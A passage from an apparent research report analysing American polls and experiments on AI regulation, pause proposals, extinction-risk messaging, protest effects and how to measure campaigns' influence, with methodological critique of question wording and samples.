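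Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% wanted more regulation in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of 1,330 citizens surveyed in early 2026 thought the government had done too little. But a YouGov poll quoted in Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) had found 72% in favour of more regulation in September 2024. Combining these different polls into a single trend could make support appear to fall.

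Most people would also keep safety rules even if AI then developed more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% took this view, while 9% would put speed first. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China and so had no obvious reason to hope for this result.

### The pause polls and their wording

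In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about the pause and estimated that 51% of the public supported it and 25% opposed it. In June, days after the CAIS statement appeared, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 adults about the statement and estimated that 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Both samples consisted of volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and Rethink Priorities adjusted the results to match the population.

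YouGov had found more support for a pause than Rethink Priorities did, between 58% and 61%. In one version of its question, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities wrote that "some" had and that others disagreed, and it thought this more neutral wording might explain its lower figure. But YouGov still found 60% support when it included an opposing view in another version, so differences between the samples may also have mattered.

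Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), a survey of 1,509 adults, found 67% support for a pause in August 2025. The 16-point difference from 2023 is poor evidence that opinion changed, because Verasight asked a different question. It asked about systems that "can outperform humans at most tasks" and a pause that would last until stronger regulations were in place. It also told people that some experts had proposed the idea, without mentioning any who opposed it.

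Polls by campaigners need to be read with extra care. AI Impacts, a research project, describes the AI Policy Institute as a "pro-caution advocacy organization" and warns that Rethink Priorities may also have an agenda. The institute found only 49% support for a legally enforced pause, so such polls do not always exaggerate. But *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows how much support depends on the alternative respondents are offered.

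| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| No company should build AI smarter than people before proving that it can control it | 82% agree |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% choose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% choose the ban, 66% the standards |
| Ban a local data centre, or allow it with no rules specific to AI | 57% choose the ban |
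| Ban a local data centre, or allow it with safeguards | 38% choose the ban, 47% the safeguards |

FLI could cite the 82% in support of its prohibition, and an opponent could cite the 21% against it. The answers are compatible, because many people would accept a ban if the only alternative were no rules. The institute published both results, and together they suggest that the public wants something closer to California's SB 1047 than to FLI's prohibition.

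### How much people care

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Worry has probably grown, but the two questions measure different things, since people can call a danger concerning when a pollster mentions it and seldom think about it otherwise.

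Gallup (2026) avoids this difficulty by asking people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of 1,200 adults named advances in computers or technology, and the share had not exceeded 1% in any month that year. Gallup may have counted some fears of losing work to AI under unemployment, and the poll came before the surge of attention in September. But in October, Navigator Research still found that AI ranked below inflation and the economy as a priority for Congress and the president.

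People can still act on their views about AI. In November 2026, voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot on them, when the question was specific and the drawbacks were local.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across topics.

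The warnings raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third. With or without the warnings, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result gives the critics some support. In the second experiment, people who had read the warnings rated immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale of how much they would matter if they occurred. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The evidence counts against a large distraction effect, but the paper's title states the conclusion more firmly than the results support.

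The experiments also measured effects on individual readers, whereas many critics worry about effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister planning a summit has to choose which dangers to cover, unlike a survey participant, who can rate them all highly.

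### Messages and messengers

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it thinks and makes decisions, changes people's opinions. In the study, 718 Americans read neutral articles about AI written in either human or plain terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views on jobs, safety testing or losing control of AI. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, and their views changed substantially. What a text claims about AI therefore seems to matter more than whether it makes AI sound like a person.

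These readers had good reason to concentrate, because they received $16.50 each and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test. People who glance at an advertisement will take in much less.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an even more attentive audience. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

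Campaigners may therefore have most to gain from newcomers, but the Harvard survey had no control group, and the people it covered had chosen to attend and were unusually worried to begin with. For comparison, the median American in a June 2023 Rethink Priorities survey put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 15%.

Hoes and Gilardi, like Hou and colleagues, measured opinions in the same session as the reading, so their results do not show whether the effects last a week. Neither team varied who gave the warning, and polls on trust give only a hint about whose warnings persuade people. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Navigator Research reports that people would most trust independent experts to regulate AI. These results seem to favour scientists, though a distrusted executive may be persuasive when he warns about his own product,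 since he has less obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers. Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, found such warnings alarming.

### Radical protest

AI protests have been too small for their effect on opinion to show up in national polls, so the best evidence comes from climate campaigns. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with the protesters and support their group less. But in the second, extreme protests made people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it than moderate protests did.

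Radical protests may even benefit moderate groups. Just Stop Oil is a British group known for blocking roads. In surveys of 1,415 people before and after its protests, those who became more aware of it also tended to become more supportive of the more moderate Friends of the Earth. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because people who follow the news closely might have changed in both ways for some other reason.

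These results may not apply to AI campaigns. Most people had heard of climate change and formed an opinion on it long before climate protesters began blocking roads. Someone who first hears of extinction risk from AI through a protest may judge the idea by the protesters.

Research on disruptive protests such as road blockades is a poor guide to how the public would react to threats or attacks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, a group opposed to superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning violence.

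### Other causes of concern

Job fears are the best explanation for the recent rise in concern about AI among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while the share who are concerned about AI in general rose from 39% to 55%. Warnings of extinction are a weaker explanation because they apply to every age group, yet concern among people over 65 stayed the same.

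Using AI has not reassured people either. In the Annenberg survey, 67% had used AI at least a few times in the past month, yet only 17% expected it to be good for the country. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that most adults think AI will put their personal information at risk. In the Annenberg survey, 49% also opposed building data centres in their area, while 21% were in favour.

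Incidents probably affect public opinion too, but unevenly. In late September 2026, after AI models had broken into real computer networks and a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic, 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 53%, had hardly changed since March. Its respondents were also more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, by 52% to 33%.

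These causes partly overlap with the campaigns. FLI's advertisements are about children and work, and campaigners publicise every serious incident. A person who worries about jobs may have got that worry from an employer, a chatbot or an FLI advertisement.

### How to isolate a campaign's effect

FLI's advertising in 2026 could have provided a good test. It ran in five states where legislators were considering AI bills, so a comparison with other states could not separate the effect of the advertisements from that of whatever had prompted the bills. FLI could instead have listed suitable towns and advertised in a randomly chosen half of them. Pollsters could then have questioned the same people before the campaign, just after it and some months later, asking about their views and whether they had written to a legislator, without mentioning the advertisements. The advertisements could also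 have featured a scientist in some towns and a parent or an executive in others.

Such a trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points in a view that half the public holds. It would need more if researchers assigned whole towns rather than individuals, and fewer if they could take account of each person's earlier answers.

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to hear about a widely reported open letter, so the next best method is to ask the same question often and look for a change when the letter appears. Rethink Priorities happened to run one survey before the CAIS statement and another after it. The share of adults who did not worry about AI at all fell from 27% in April 2023 to 24% in June, a change that Rethink Priorities thought might be negligible. The second survey began only three days after the statement,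 so it could have missed a slower effect.

The effect of private briefings would be easier to test. ControlAI could randomly choose which members of parliament to approach first, then compare their questions, amendments and votes with those of members not yet approached. Unlike a poll of the public, this would measure influence on legislators directly.
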